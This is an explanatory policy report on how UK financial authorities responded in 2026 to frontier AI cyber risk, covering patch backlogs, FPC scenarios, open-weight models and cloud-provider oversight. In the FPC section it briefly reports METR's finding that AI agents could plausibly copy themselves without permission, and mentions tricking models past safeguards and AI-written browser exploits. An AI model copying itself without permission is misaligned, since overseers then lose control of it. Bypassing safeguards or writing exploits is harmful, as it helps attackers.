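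CMORG allowed a firm that cannot install a fix at once to use other protections in the meantime. FS-ISAC had been stricter in April, when it told firms to end long-standing exceptions wherever a fix existed and not to assume that other protections would be enough. A bank can follow both by blocking outside files for a few days while it tests the fix, but still relying on that block two years later would fit poorly with both.

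The guidance also covers AI tools that banks might use for defence. CMORG advised firms to govern AI as something with privileged access, like an administrator who can change important systems. AI agents should "fail safely", and staff should watch them for unexpected behaviour. A model that installs fixes unsupervised could install a faulty one, so a sensible bank would let it act alone only on changes that are easy to reverse.

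Finally, CMORG asked firms to plan for large-scale patching across connected systems, which no bank can do by itself. If a payment system and its member banks all need the same update, they have to agree on the order in which to install it and keep enough of the network running. The authorities had asked each firm to prepare for many flaws at once but had not mentioned coordinating the repairs.

CMORG's guidance remains voluntary, and the group expects to revise it as AI develops. The guidance has mainly practical value, since a head of security can use it to ask the board for emergency powers that the joint statement only implies.

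### Legal force

The authorities wrote in a footnote that the joint statement was "not intended to introduce new expectations" and that it brought together existing messages, so a firm does not break any rule merely by ignoring it. But in the main text they wrote that firms "need to take action" in line with the rules on operational resilience, which supervisors can enforce.

If an attacker stopped a bank's payments in September by using a flaw whose fix came out in June, the PRA could ask whether the bank had updated its severe but plausible scenarios after 15 May and why it had still not installed the fix after three months. The bank would struggle to argue that it had not been warned. Any penalty would rest on the older rules, with the joint statement as evidence of what its managers should have known.

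Lawyers read it much the same way. Baker McKenzie called it a clear supervisory signal and linked it to the FCA's existing requirements on governance, systems and controls. The firm expected supervisors to judge those controls against a more demanding threat. Hopkins (2026), in *Frontier AI and cyber resilience*, wrote that the regulatory baseline was unchanged but that expectations about how firms apply it were rising. He advised "reassessment rather than reinvention". This reading follows from the rules, although law firms have some commercial interest in treating such documents as important. A bank has to withstand any plausible disruption, and the authorities had just told banks that worse disruption was plausible.

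Cooley's *Busy Week for AI* (2026) described the statement as a timely reminder of existing duties but said more formal guidance or rules might follow. This referred partly to the FCA, which on 14 May had reopened a call for examples of good and poor uses of AI. In July Bailey told MPs that the Bank and PRA's upcoming consultation on cyber risk management would consider issues relevant to frontier AI.

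The footnote is right about the law but understates the statement's importance, and a bank that read only the footnote might change nothing. RegAlert, which republishes regulatory news, made the opposite mistake. In its summary of the Bank's version, it wrote that firms "must" adopt AI-enabled defences, when the authorities had only asked firms to consider them.

### Old advice and basic defences

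The authorities can be criticised for answering a new threat with old advice. They said that boards should understand cyber risk, and that firms should know what software they run and keep good back-ups. Most of this would have been familiar to a bank's head of security in 2016. The authorities themselves said that they were reinforcing existing messages, and the October practices they recommended were published before Mythos was publicly known.

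In 2025 the regulators reviewed 13 of their own simulated attacks, known as CBEST. The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST thematic* lists the weaknesses that let the hired attackers in, including unpatched systems, weak passwords, networks without proper internal barriers and helpdesks that did not check who was calling. Some staff kept passwords in spreadsheets or open shared folders. The attackers used 469 successful tactics, about 36 per exercise. If people could get into major institutions this way, an attacker with a frontier model would not need an unknown flaw to do the same.

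More than 40,000 flaws received an official identification number in 2025, according to NCSC figures reported by Digital Watch, while the main American catalogue of exploited flaws added about 400. Attackers had used only around 40 of those before a fix was available. The NCSC concluded that, for most organisations, installing known fixes and controlling access still matter more than undiscovered flaws. New York's financial regulator took the same view in a May letter, writing that the "best preparation for Frontier AI Models is a robust cybersecurity program," as quoted in Deloitte's *Frontier AI cyber risk*.

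The 2025 figures may be a poor guide to later years, however, because exploits take much less work to write with models like Mythos. If attackers can use 4,000 flaws a year instead of 400, a bank that fixes only flaws already under attack will miss many more. Basic defences would still help, because an intruder who gets in through an unknown flaw still has to get past access controls and network barriers. But the bank would have to apply these defences to far more systems, and quickly.

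The better criticism is therefore about speed. *Vulnerability management*, from ORX, an association for operational risk managers in finance, reports a complaint from a 2026 industry forum that firms were having to "solve a 20-year problem in 6 months". Banks have known for years that they should replace old systems, but they have put it off because replacement is expensive and can go wrong. The authorities were right about what firms should do, but another reminder does not make replacement cheaper, and they gave boards no deadline and no common measure of progress. Supervisors would have to supply both, firm by firm.

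### Smaller firms

The joint statement applies to every regulated firm, from the largest banks to small lenders and payment companies. Bailey wrote that the Bank had also engaged with non-systemic firms, whose failure would not threaten the whole system. But much of the advice came from the experience of big banks. The October 2025 practices, for instance, were mostly those of large, complex firms, although the regulators thought the principles would often apply more widely.

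A building society with five IT staff can turn on automatic updates, require a second proof of identity at login, and keep a back-up that an intruder cannot alter, even though it cannot run a separate emergency data centre or watch its network all night. The NCSC recommends Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certificate for basic controls of this kind. For firms that want to be tested by simulated attackers, the regulators introduced STAR-FS in 2024, which is open to a wider range of firms than CBEST.

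Small firms also have fewer old systems and fewer committees, so some can install a fix the day it arrives. Their main difficulty is likely to be relying on suppliers. A small lender may rent its whole banking system from another company, which does most of the patching. The lender still has to keep its important services within their tolerances, but it can do little to hurry a supplier with hundreds of bigger customers.

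The FCA wrote up its review of frontier AI mainly for small and medium-sized firms, and said it contained no new rules, guidance or expectations. It suggested that these firms ask key suppliers how they are preparing for AI being used to find flaws and for having more fixes to handle. A lender that gets a vague answer can ask again together with the supplier's other customers, arrange a substitute for the service, or look for another supplier.

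## The Financial Policy Committee's three cyber scenarios, July 2026

In March the FPC concentrated on how financial firms were using AI and published no separate finding on attackers. It met again on 26 June, eleven weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos. According to the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 26 June 2026* (2026), it judged that frontier AI could pose material risks to UK financial stability, through both cyber attacks and failures in firms' own operations.

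The FPC's full assessment came out on 7 July in the half-yearly *Financial Stability Report*. In a Bank of England survey of financial firms, run before the latest models appeared, 82% of respondents had put cyber attacks among the five biggest risks to the financial system, and 26% had put them first. To assess how much worse the risk could get, the FPC named three factors that would decide whether AI helped attackers more than defenders, and described three scenarios that might follow.

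### Capability, spread and adaptation

One factor is how much further the models improve. Nobody had shown that a model could break into a well-defended bank reliably and undetected, since AISI's tests had no active defenders. The FPC also cited METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, which had concluded in May that agents inside the leading AI companies could plausibly install copies of themselves without permission, but not robustly. The FPC took this as a sign that models still struggle to work persistently and covertly in realistic conditions.

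It warned firms not to rely on those limits. METR estimated that the best models of 2020 could do software tasks that take a person a few seconds, while the latest could do 16-hour tasks half the time. By early 2026, METR estimated that this task length was doubling about every four months, down from its earlier estimate of about seven.

Better models might help attackers more than banks, because an attacker needs only one flaw that a bank has overlooked, while the bank has to deal with all of them. The FPC saw a danger that AI would speed up finding and exploiting flaws more than the longer job of checking, ranking, testing and safely installing fixes.

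The next factor is how quickly attackers get hold of such models. In July the FPC thought defenders might have easier access than attackers. The leading developers kept secret their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has the weights can run the model. Customers could use the models only through the developers' services, where the developers tried to block harmful requests, and heavy use was expensive.

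The FPC expected these barriers to delay misuse but not prevent it. Attackers might trick a model into ignoring its safeguards, take over a trusted customer's account or steal the model's weights. Running a model was also getting cheaper, and some developers publish their models' weights. According to the FPC's evidence, these "open-weight" models were perhaps only four to eight months behind the best closed ones, and users could often remove their safeguards easily. They also cost less to run, so the FPC thought they might become dangerous before they had fully caught up. In June the NCSC and its partner agencies in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance had warned that frontier AI's cyber abilities were developing over months, not years.

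The last factor is how quickly firms adapt. Each manual step in fixing a flaw leaves a bank more exposed when attackers move faster. This is the only one of the three factors that a bank can do much about, and the one that supervisors can influence most directly.

### From strain to a system-wide attack

In the best case, models do not rapidly become much better at attacking, their existing abilities do not spread quickly to attackers, and defenders adapt fast enough. Large firms, their main suppliers and the important open-source projects fix flaws faster than attackers can exploit them at scale, so the backlog of unfixed flaws stays roughly stable.

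Even then, banks would be constantly installing fixes, some of which would cause outages. They would have less money for new products. They might also come to depend on a handful of AI companies to find and fix their flaws, which is itself a risk. Weeks before the FPC published this scenario, a US government order had led Anthropic to withdraw two models worldwide. Attacks on companies outside finance could leave some borrowers temporarily short of cash to repay their loans, but the FPC assumed that banks' losses would be small.

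In the middle scenario, models improve but still can't reliably attack well-defended targets by themselves. The large banks, the major suppliers and the authorities adapt, while many smaller firms lag behind. The damage comes through services that several firms share. For example, an attacker might break into a company that runs computer systems for 20 small lenders, or the company might shut down its service as a precaution. Either way, all 20 could lose the service at once, including those that had fixed every flaw in their own systems. A failure in telecoms or energy could have the same effect.

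In the worst case, models become much better at attacking, attackers get them quickly through a leak or an open-weight release, and firms do not keep up. Known but unfixed flaws pile up, many of them in software that the whole sector uses. Attackers exploit the same flaw at several firms or suppliers at once, or firms rush to install poorly tested fixes. Suppliers cannot help all their customers at the same time, and the disruption spreads through payments, trading, clearing and settlement. If nobody can tell how far the attack has spread, people may lose confidence in the wider financial system.

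The FPC called the three scenarios "indicative" and gave no probabilities for them. It also didn't estimate the damage in figures, although the same publication gave precise figures for a collapse in AI shares. Leaving out probabilities was honest, because there is no history from which to estimate the chance of such an attack. A bank choosing what to rehearse has little need of them, since the resilience rules require it to prepare for severe but plausible disruption however likely it is. Probabilities matter more when the authorities have to decide whether to make firms pay for expensive new recovery systems, because the case for those systems depends partly on how likely the worst case is.

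The scenarios can also happen together. A large bank with a good engineering team could be in the best case while a small company that supplies its software is already in the worst.

### Patching as a source of risk

In all three scenarios, firms have to install more patches, and faster. The Bank of England is urging firms to patch, but it also recorded the FPC's judgement that patching "could itself become a source of systemic operational risk". Governor Bailey told reporters on 7 July that operational risks were likely to rise as firms accelerated patching (Bailey, 2026, *Financial Stability Report Press Conference*).

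The FPC's evidence that the number of fixes would rise came mainly from companies already using frontier models. By 22 May Anthropic had used Mythos Preview to find 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities in open-source software, and had disclosed 1,596 of them to the maintainers of 281 projects. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that the model produced, before anyone has checked it.

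Mythos had rated 6,202 of the candidates as high or critical, according to Anthropic. Security experts had checked 1,752 of these and confirmed 1,587 as real, or 90.6%, but agreed with the severity rating for only 1,094. The 90.6% rate may not hold for all 23,019 candidates, because the experts had checked only findings that Mythos had rated high or critical.

Figures from software makers are easier to interpret because they count problems in the makers' own products. Palo Alto Networks, whose firewalls protect many company networks, reported 75 security issues in its May update, grouped into 26 publicly recorded vulnerabilities. It usually reported fewer than five such vulnerabilities a month, and it said that frontier models had found most of the new ones. Mozilla fixed 423 bugs in its Firefox browser in one month, about 20 times its normal rate. Microsoft expected its patch releases to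 keep growing for some time.

A few browser updates can deliver all 423 of Mozilla's fixes, but updating a bank's firewall can be harder. The firewall sits between the bank and the outside world, so a faulty update may cut the bank off from its customers, and an unfixed flaw may let attackers in.

The following example, with invented numbers, shows how quickly a bank can fall behind. Next month's backlog is this month's backlog, plus the flaws reported during the month, minus the flaws fixed:

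next backlog = current backlog + flaws reported − flaws fixed

The bank starts with 1,000 open flaws. In a normal month it learns of another 200 and fixes 200, so the backlog stays at 1,000. About 1% of its fixes, or two a month, break something. Staff reverse these and install corrected versions before the month ends.

Now reports rise fivefold, to 1,000 a month. If the bank still fixes 200 a month, the backlog grows by 800 a month, reaching 1,800 after one month and 5,800 after six. To stop this growth, the bank has to fix 1,000 flaws a month.

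| Invented case | Reported per month | Fixed per month | Backlog after six months | Fixes that go wrong per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 200 | 200 | 1,000 | 2 |
| Fivefold rise, same pace of fixing | 1,000 | 200 | 5,800 | 2 |
| Fivefold rise, faster fixing, 1% failure rate | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10 |
| Fivefold rise, rushed fixing, 3% failure rate | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 30 |

The last row illustrates the FPC's concern. The bank has kept its backlog under control, but it has 15 times as many faulty fixes as before. If one faulty fix in 20 stops an important service such as payments, rushed fixing would increase these outages from about one every ten months to three every two months, even without an attacker.

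Whether the failure rate would rise depends on how firms speed up their fixes. UK Finance (2026) warned of "change fatigue" and of limits on how much firms can test. If tired staff approve fixes without enough tests, the rate may exceed 3%. Automated tests, and installing each fix on a few machines first, could keep the rate at 1% or even reduce it. A bank can also fix dangerous flaws first and let trivial ones wait, if it can tell them apart.

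### When banks share a supplier

Systemic risk arises when many banks fail together. A disruption at one bank is not a systemic event, because its customers can often pay in other ways and other banks can help. A supplier that many banks share can therefore matter more than the backlog at any one bank.

Suppose ten banks each install an update on the same night, and each update has a 1% chance of stopping that bank's payments. If the banks use different software and their failures are unrelated, the chance that five or more stop that night is about one in 40 million. If all ten use the same program, so a bad update would break it everywhere, there is a 1% chance that all ten stop. The expected number of failures is the same in both cases, but only the second is likely to threaten the financial system.

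Similarly, an attacker can use a flaw in a common component against every firm that has not yet fixed it, whereas a flaw in a program that one bank wrote for itself is useful only against that bank. Even a bank with no backlog of fixes would be unable to make payments if the company that processes them went down.

Recovery is also harder, because a supplier that normally has one customer in trouble at a time may suddenly have 50, all asking for the same engineers and each wanting its own proof that reconnecting is safe.

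The FPC was most concerned here about smaller suppliers and common software components. The big technology companies have large security teams, and several had early access to Mythos. A company with 30 staff that supplies a specialised program to half the country's building societies would have neither, and few people outside those societies may know of it. At its June meeting, the FPC wanted the authorities to assess how resilient both the smaller and the largest suppliers should be.

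### What the FPC asked for

The FPC told firms to plan for a large and continuing flow of fixes rather than a temporary surge. A bank that hires contractors for six months to clear its backlog will fall behind again when they leave if the flow has not slowed. In the invented example, the backlog would grow by 800 flaws a month if the bank went back to making 200 fixes a month.

The FPC otherwise mostly endorsed work already under way, including the May joint statement. It raised three questions for the authorities: whether the most important services need stronger recovery options, such as a bare metal rebuild; what to expect of technology suppliers; and whether the sector should share more of its defences. Sharing defences would help small firms most. The Bank of England also reported that the FPC supported plans by GCHQ, the NCSC's parent agency, for a national cyber defence capability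 that would use advanced AI.

The FPC has a legal power to make formal Recommendations but did not use it for these scenarios. Its two outstanding Recommendations concerned the remit of the pensions regulator and the share of large mortgages that lenders may issue. The scenarios placed no new duty on anyone, but they were a stronger warning than anything the FPC had published on AI and attackers in March.

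### The spread of open-weight models

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* soon provided evidence on the second factor. It estimated that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2 separately and found its cyber abilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. That put it some way short of Mythos, since Opus 4.6 had never completed AISI's simulated corporate network. CAISI considered GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. But its safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop exploits, and because anyone can download the model, its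 developer cannot take it back from criminals who already have a copy.

By October the best open-weight model was its successor, GLM-5.3. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported on 16 October that GLM-5.3 matched the scores of the best closed models from six or seven months earlier on an index of cyber ability. That was roughly spring 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos. The score does not establish that GLM-5.3 could carry out the same attacks as Mythos, and closed models had improved since then. But for a bank with old software, whether a freely available model is good enough to break in matters more than how far it trails the newest closed model.

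Epoch AI reported a more practical test on 29 October. Firefox is open-source, so fixes to its code can become public before users receive the update that contains them. The researchers gave GLM-5.3 such fixes, and it used them to locate the flaws and write working "one-click" exploits for six releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each.

This casts some doubt on the FPC's best case, in which defenders stay ahead by finding and fixing flaws first. The test also combined all three of the FPC's factors: the model was capable, anyone could use it, and users' only remaining defence was to receive the update quickly.

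The estimates from AISI and Epoch AI both fall within the four-to-eight-month range that the FPC had used. The FPC had called open-weight models an important "medium-term issue", which in hindsight seems to slightly understate the urgency. By the end of October, less than four months later, researchers had used an open-weight model to write exploits for a browser with millions of users.

### Flaws found and flaws fixed

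The best public evidence on the third factor comes from Anthropic's record of the flaws it has reported in open-source software. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gives the figures for 22 May, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for 2 November.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
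| Patched, as far as Anthropic knew | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws that had been patched doubled from about 6% to 12%, but the number of unpatched flaws almost tripled. Between the two dates, the number of reported flaws rose by 3,491 and the number patched rose by 532, which is between six and seven new reports for every new patch. The comparison is rough, because Anthropic had removed many duplicates by November and some of the reported flaws may not be real. Even so, the backlog grew much as it did in the second row of the invented example.

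Outsiders had worried about the shortage of patches for months. In June, Schneier (2026) complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had a patch, that something about the data seemed "fishy" and that Anthropic would not release the details. Part of the explanation was that the maintainers had had only a few weeks, though this was a weaker excuse by November.

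VulnCheck, a company that tracks which flaws attackers use, gives an even lower count in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). It found only 217 entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, 15 of them since September. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) compared this with the 4,866 flaws reported to maintainers. VulnCheck counted ledger entries, while Anthropic's 629 is its overall total of known patches, and it is not clear why the two differ so much. Nearly nine in ten of the reported flaws had no known fix by Anthropic's count, and more by VulnCheck's.

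Many maintainers are volunteers, and by May some had asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly because they needed time to write patches. Some of the reports also waste their time. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic and had gone through 34 by early November. Of those, 19 were not vulnerabilities and he confirmed six as low in severity, according to Infosecurity Magazine. That is a much lower rate than the 94.2% of findings that outside security firms had confirmed as real by November. But curl is one project, and Anthropic sends many findings to maintainers without having those firms check them first.

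Companies that fix their own code can move much faster. In the three weeks after Anthropic released its Claude Security tool, customers used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reported that Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, compared with 5,500 from Anthropic's own scans of open-source software between April and October. Anthropic did not say how many of the 129,000 the partners had fixed. The open-source record therefore probably understates how fast Microsoft or Cisco can patch flaws, but it is a better guide to the small common components that worried the FPC in its middle scenario.

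A bank also still has work to do after the maintainer releases a patch, and Anthropic notes that its count of patches does not show how widely they have been installed.

### Flaws that attackers used

The number of published flaws rose much faster than specialists had expected. In July, APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) cited a forecast of roughly 66,000 for the year by FIRST, an international association of security teams. By 18 November the total had passed 100,000, according to *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026). The total for all of 2025 was a little over 40,000, by the NCSC's figures. Epoch AI thought that easier discovery almost certainly explained some of the rise, but warned against attributing all of it to AI.

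Attackers did not use most of these flaws. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) identified 495 flaws with a first known attack in the first half of 2026, equal to 1.4% of the number published in that period, down from 1.9% a year earlier. Attackers were no more likely to use flaws that AI had found, having used 14 of 1,061, or 1.3%.

If the same 1.4% applied to the invented bank, attackers would use about 14 of its original 1,000 open flaws, and about 81 of the 5,800 it would have after six months of falling behind. The bank would not know in advance which flaws attackers would use.

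These figures are evidence against the worst case, at least for the first half of the year. VulnCheck researcher Patrick Garrity concluded that, for now, frontier AI was more likely to help defenders than attackers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* (2026). Defenders gain when a software maker finds and fixes a flaw before any attacker knows about it, even if the flaw adds to the published total.

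But a low percentage can hide a growing problem. Researchers can count only the attacks they know about, and attackers may first use a flaw months after it is published. One successful attack on a shared supplier could also do more harm than hundreds of attacks on small websites, but either case would count as one flaw if the attackers used only one.

Defenders also had less time to act. The median time from a flaw's publication to its first known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. A bank that needs 24 days to fix a flaw would still typically finish before attackers exploited it, but one that needs several months would not. For almost a quarter of the exploited flaws, attacks had started by the day of publication, so even fast patching would have been too late. Against those, a bank depends on its other defences and its ability to recover.

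Later figures are less comforting. On 30 September, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) reported that AI was measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. Monthly disclosures doubled from 5,045 in January to 10,477 in July, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026). Attackers exploited an average of 10.5 flaws a month in 2025 and 18 a month in 2026. Google's count is much lower than VulnCheck's, so they are not directly comparable, but both suggest that exploitation was growing more slowly than disclosure.

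Google thought that most of the growth in exploitation came from flaws that were already public, and that AI tools which analyse patches might have helped attackers exploit them quickly. That fits Epoch AI's Firefox test. In one case, an AI system run by Hacktron AI found a flaw in BeyondTrust software that support staff use to control computers remotely. One group of attackers was exploiting the flaw within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups were doing so within a week. Given how quickly attackers acted, CMORG's advice in June to fix some flaws within days or hours looks reasonable.

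The evidence up to November best fits the FPC's middle scenario. Models kept improving and spreading, large software makers found huge numbers of flaws, and the unpaid maintainers of shared components fell behind. The growing open-source backlog is part of the worst case, but the exploitation figures do not yet show attackers taking advantage of it on a similar scale.

The FPC's scenarios depend on whether banks and their suppliers are fixing flaws faster than new ones arrive. That is the most important number, and it is missing because the public counts cover software makers and attackers, not banks. Supervisors can ask each bank for its backlog of unfixed flaws and its rate of failed fixes. The FPC could use a sector-wide total to determine which scenario Britain was in, and publishing the total without naming firms would give attackers little help.

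## MPs' second round of questions and the oversight of cloud providers, June and July 2026

Meg Hillier wrote to the Bank about frontier AI and cyber security on 25 June 2026, the day before the FPC met to assess the same risk. She also wrote to the FCA and the NCSC. Governor Andrew Bailey replied on 9 July. On the morning of 14 July, the Treasury Committee published her letter as *Correspondence to Bank of England on frontier AI models* (2026) and questioned him. Between his reply and the hearing, the Treasury at last used its power over technology suppliers, naming four cloud companies as critical third parties.

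### Who is in charge

Hillier had asked which part of the system led on financial services, and whether the Bank had received support from the rest of government. Bailey replied that regulators, government and the national security authorities shared responsibility. He answered the first question most directly in a footnote, where he named HM Treasury as the lead government department for the sector's resilience. He had no complaints about the support the Bank had received.

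In a written answer of 4 June, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Financial Services* (2026), the Treasury minister Lord Livermore said that the Treasury "works with the financial authorities, industry and with international partners". This describes a modest, coordinating role, in which the Treasury would rely on the PRA or the FCA to deal with a bank that was slow to fix its software.

This division is clear enough for ordinary work. Supervisors will contact a bank that has a large backlog of flaws, and they can ask the NCSC about the threat. The arrangement is weaker when one body has to wait for another, or when a danger comes from outside finance. Bailey acknowledged that banks depend on energy and telecoms, which the financial authorities do not supervise. He hoped that the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would help with this, "if effectively implemented".

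In his letter, Bailey explained what each body does but not who decides if they disagree. If a supplier to 40 banks were attacked, for example, the NCSC might want the banks to disconnect at once, while the Bank of England might fear that disconnecting would stop payments. Someone would have to choose within the hour, and "shared responsibility" leaves it unclear who that would be. The authorities may well have settled this among themselves, but Bailey did not say so.

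### What the Bank would not disclose

Bailey declined to publish information about individual firms' preparedness, use of AI tools or cyber defences because he said it was supervisory information specific to each firm. He instead gave the Committee an assessment of the whole sector.

The refusal was reasonable, since a public list of the worst-defended banks would help attackers and might frighten depositors. But Bailey's assessment contained no figures on British firms. He wrote that "many firms" were already using the latest AI models available to them to strengthen their defences, without saying how many or whether their defences had improved. The Bank had published anonymous figures from its simulated attacks the year before, so it could probably have given MPs something similar, such as the typical time firms took to fix a serious flaw.

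Bailey said even less about the Bank's own systems, which banks use to settle large payments with one another. He said the Bank was doing what it asked of firms, keeping its defences up to date and working with AI companies, financial firms and foreign counterparts. In his letter to the Daily Mail two weeks later, he added that the Bank had "the right investment, expertise and capabilities". MPs had no public evidence to check this against. Harriett Baldwin had asked a Bank director about its back-up plans in October 2025 and got no real answer, and the public knew little more by July 2026.

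### The hearing on 14 July

The hearing covered the whole *Financial Stability Report*, from mortgages to stablecoins, and only nine of its 75 numbered questions dealt directly with frontier AI, AI agents or cloud providers. But Bailey also raised AI in answer to other questions. According to the Treasury Committee's transcript, Hillier began by asking whether the risks to financial stability had increased since January. Bailey called his answer "an unambiguous yes" and gave two reasons, the conflict in the Gulf and the cyber risk from frontier AI. When another MP asked about staff working on climate risk, Bailey said that the Bank had to put its people where the risks were, and that AI had "come up the league table very rapidly".

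Bobby Dean, who asked most of the questions on AI, suggested that critics would now say "I told you so" and asked what the Bank had failed to foresee. Bailey replied that the developers had not foreseen it either. That is a good excuse for missing the date and size of the jump, but a weaker answer to Dean's next point, that the MPs' inquiry had heard the sector was under-prepared for advances in AI.

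Dean also asked whether Bailey still believed that the existing frameworks were fine and could be "technology-agnostic". Bailey distinguished attacks using frontier AI from the risks of banks' own AI and praised the MPs' report on those risks, but he did not answer yes or no. He had been more forthcoming in his letter, where he wrote that the Bank was considering whether the present standard of recovery across regulated firms was still adequate. The Bank seems to have thought that the rules could stay but the recovery standard might have to rise.

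Bailey said that the same models would strengthen both attackers and defenders, so banks had to find and fix their flaws first, and that this was "getting much more challenging". Dean asked what would happen to an ordinary firm if attackers found the flaws first. Bailey described attacks that disrupt a firm's systems, often followed by blackmail, and attacks that steal information. He did not estimate how long a bank might be out of action or what that might cost.

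He said that an attacker could not simply go home, plug in Mythos and begin. But he added that a more powerful model replaced each one after only two or three months, that the developers themselves expected open-source versions, and that China was only some months behind.

Bailey told MPs that a human agent who exceeds a bank's instructions can be liable. Because an AI agent is not a legal person, he thought the bank would probably be responsible for everything the agent did. He stressed that he was not a lawyer and that this had hardly been tested. John Grady, a lawyer by training, asked for a written answer, and Bailey sent a letter on 17 July (Treasury Committee, *Correspondence from the Governor of the Bank of England to the Chair*, 2026). The question matters for banks considering letting agents trade or make payments, but it has little to do with criminals using Mythos.

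Dean's last questions on the subject were about the cloud companies, whose designation had taken effect the day before. He asked how far the Bank could see into their "black boxes". Nathanaël Benjamin said that supervision by the PRA was only now "going to begin". He had no concerns about the four companies' openness. Asked whether the Bank had the staff and knowledge to hold them to account, he said that the PRA had "entire divisions" of specialists in operational resilience.

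That was the best answer available on the second day of the regime, but it is not strong evidence. Someone who understands how a bank recovers from an outage may know much less about how Amazon keeps thousands of customers' data separate. A better test will be whether the regulators find problems that the companies had not told them about.

### How a supplier becomes a critical third party

The legal basis is the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, which Parliament amended in 2023 to give the regulators powers over important suppliers. Under section 312L, the Treasury may designate a supplier only if it thinks a failure or disruption of the supplier's services to financial firms could threaten the stability of the UK financial system, or confidence in it. Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider* (2026) calls this test narrow. Even a large, well-known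 supplier can fail it if banks could manage without its services.

Linklaters' *UK lays out six month process to choose critical third parties* describes the usual procedure:

1. One of the financial regulators recommends a supplier to the Treasury.
2. If the Treasury sees merit in the recommendation, it writes to the supplier, which has three months to respond in meetings and in writing.
3. Within another three months the Treasury decides, and tells the supplier which of its services are material.

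The Treasury then designates the supplier by regulations, so every designated supplier's name is public. It can also designate a supplier without a recommendation, according to its guidance (HM Treasury, 2024).

A designated supplier must identify and manage the risks to its critical services. It must also communicate openly and promptly with the regulators and the firms that rely on it, especially in a major incident, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). Claims Journal (2024) reported that suppliers would also have to document how they manage their risks.

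The Bank, the PRA and the FCA oversee these suppliers jointly. They can gather information, assess a supplier's resilience, and make and enforce rules that apply only to critical third parties, as HM Treasury's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* sets out. They can also require the section 166 reports they already use for banks.

These powers cover only the systemic services that a supplier provides to the financial sector. The regulators do not authorise the supplier as they would a bank. In a letter to MPs quoted by the law firm HSF Kramer (2026), the Treasury wrote that designation "does not imply any judgement on the quality, security or reliability" of the services. A bank that uses Amazon's cloud is still responsible for its own back-ups and contingency plans.

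### The delay before the first designations

The regulators' final rules for critical third parties had been in force since 1 January 2025. Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* (2026) describes the cloud outage of October 2025 as a sign of how deeply finance had come to depend on cloud providers. When the Treasury Committee pressed her on 4 November, Lucy Rigby, then economic secretary to the Treasury, said the first companies would be named by the same time in 2026. Financial Institutions News' *Treasury responds to criticism over delays in designating critical third parties* describes this as the government's first date for naming companies.

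Rigby added that the regulators had to make recommendations before the Treasury's process could start. Her caveat shows the weakness of shared responsibility better than anything in Bailey's letter, because each body could truthfully say that another had a step to take. The Treasury was waiting for the regulators, who could not oversee any supplier until the Treasury acted. The Treasury's own guidance allowed it to go first, though it may have had good reasons to wait, since the regulators knew far more about which services banks relied on.

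The Treasury made the regulations on 8 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *HM Treasury adopted regulations designating 4 cloud service providers* (2026). It announced them on 10 July and brought them into force on 13 July. By then, the regime had existed for more than 18 months with no company under its oversight. The Treasury still met Rigby's target almost four months early and the MPs' end-of-year deadline more than five months early.

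Mythos probably did not cause the designations. If the Treasury took the usual six months, it must have started in about January, three months before Anthropic announced the model. The October outage and the MPs' complaints better explain why the process began. Ministers may have had more reason to finish on time because of Mythos, and Bailey wrote that frontier AI reinforced the importance of the regime.

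The European Union began eight months earlier. Its supervisors named 19 critical technology suppliers in November 2025 under a similar law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act. The lengths of the two lists are weak evidence of which authority oversees its suppliers better.

### Cloud companies and AI developers

The MPs had asked for "the major AI and cloud providers". The Treasury designated the four largest cloud providers to British finance: Amazon Web Services EMEA SARL, Google Cloud EMEA Limited, Microsoft Ireland Operations Limited and Oracle Corporation UK Limited. It chose one legal entity in each group, so the duties fall on a European or British company rather than the whole American business.

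This met the part of the demand about cloud providers. Whether it met the part about AI is less clear. The Treasury's announcement was about cloud services and did not mention AI models, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was on the list. But Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell access to AI models through their clouds, and the regulators might be able to ask about such a model if a bank's important service relied on it.

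Hillier welcomed the decision and said that the Committee would now watch how the regulators used the regime. She thought "there may come a time" when the government would have to consider designating specific AI firms, a much softer position than her Committee's demand in January.

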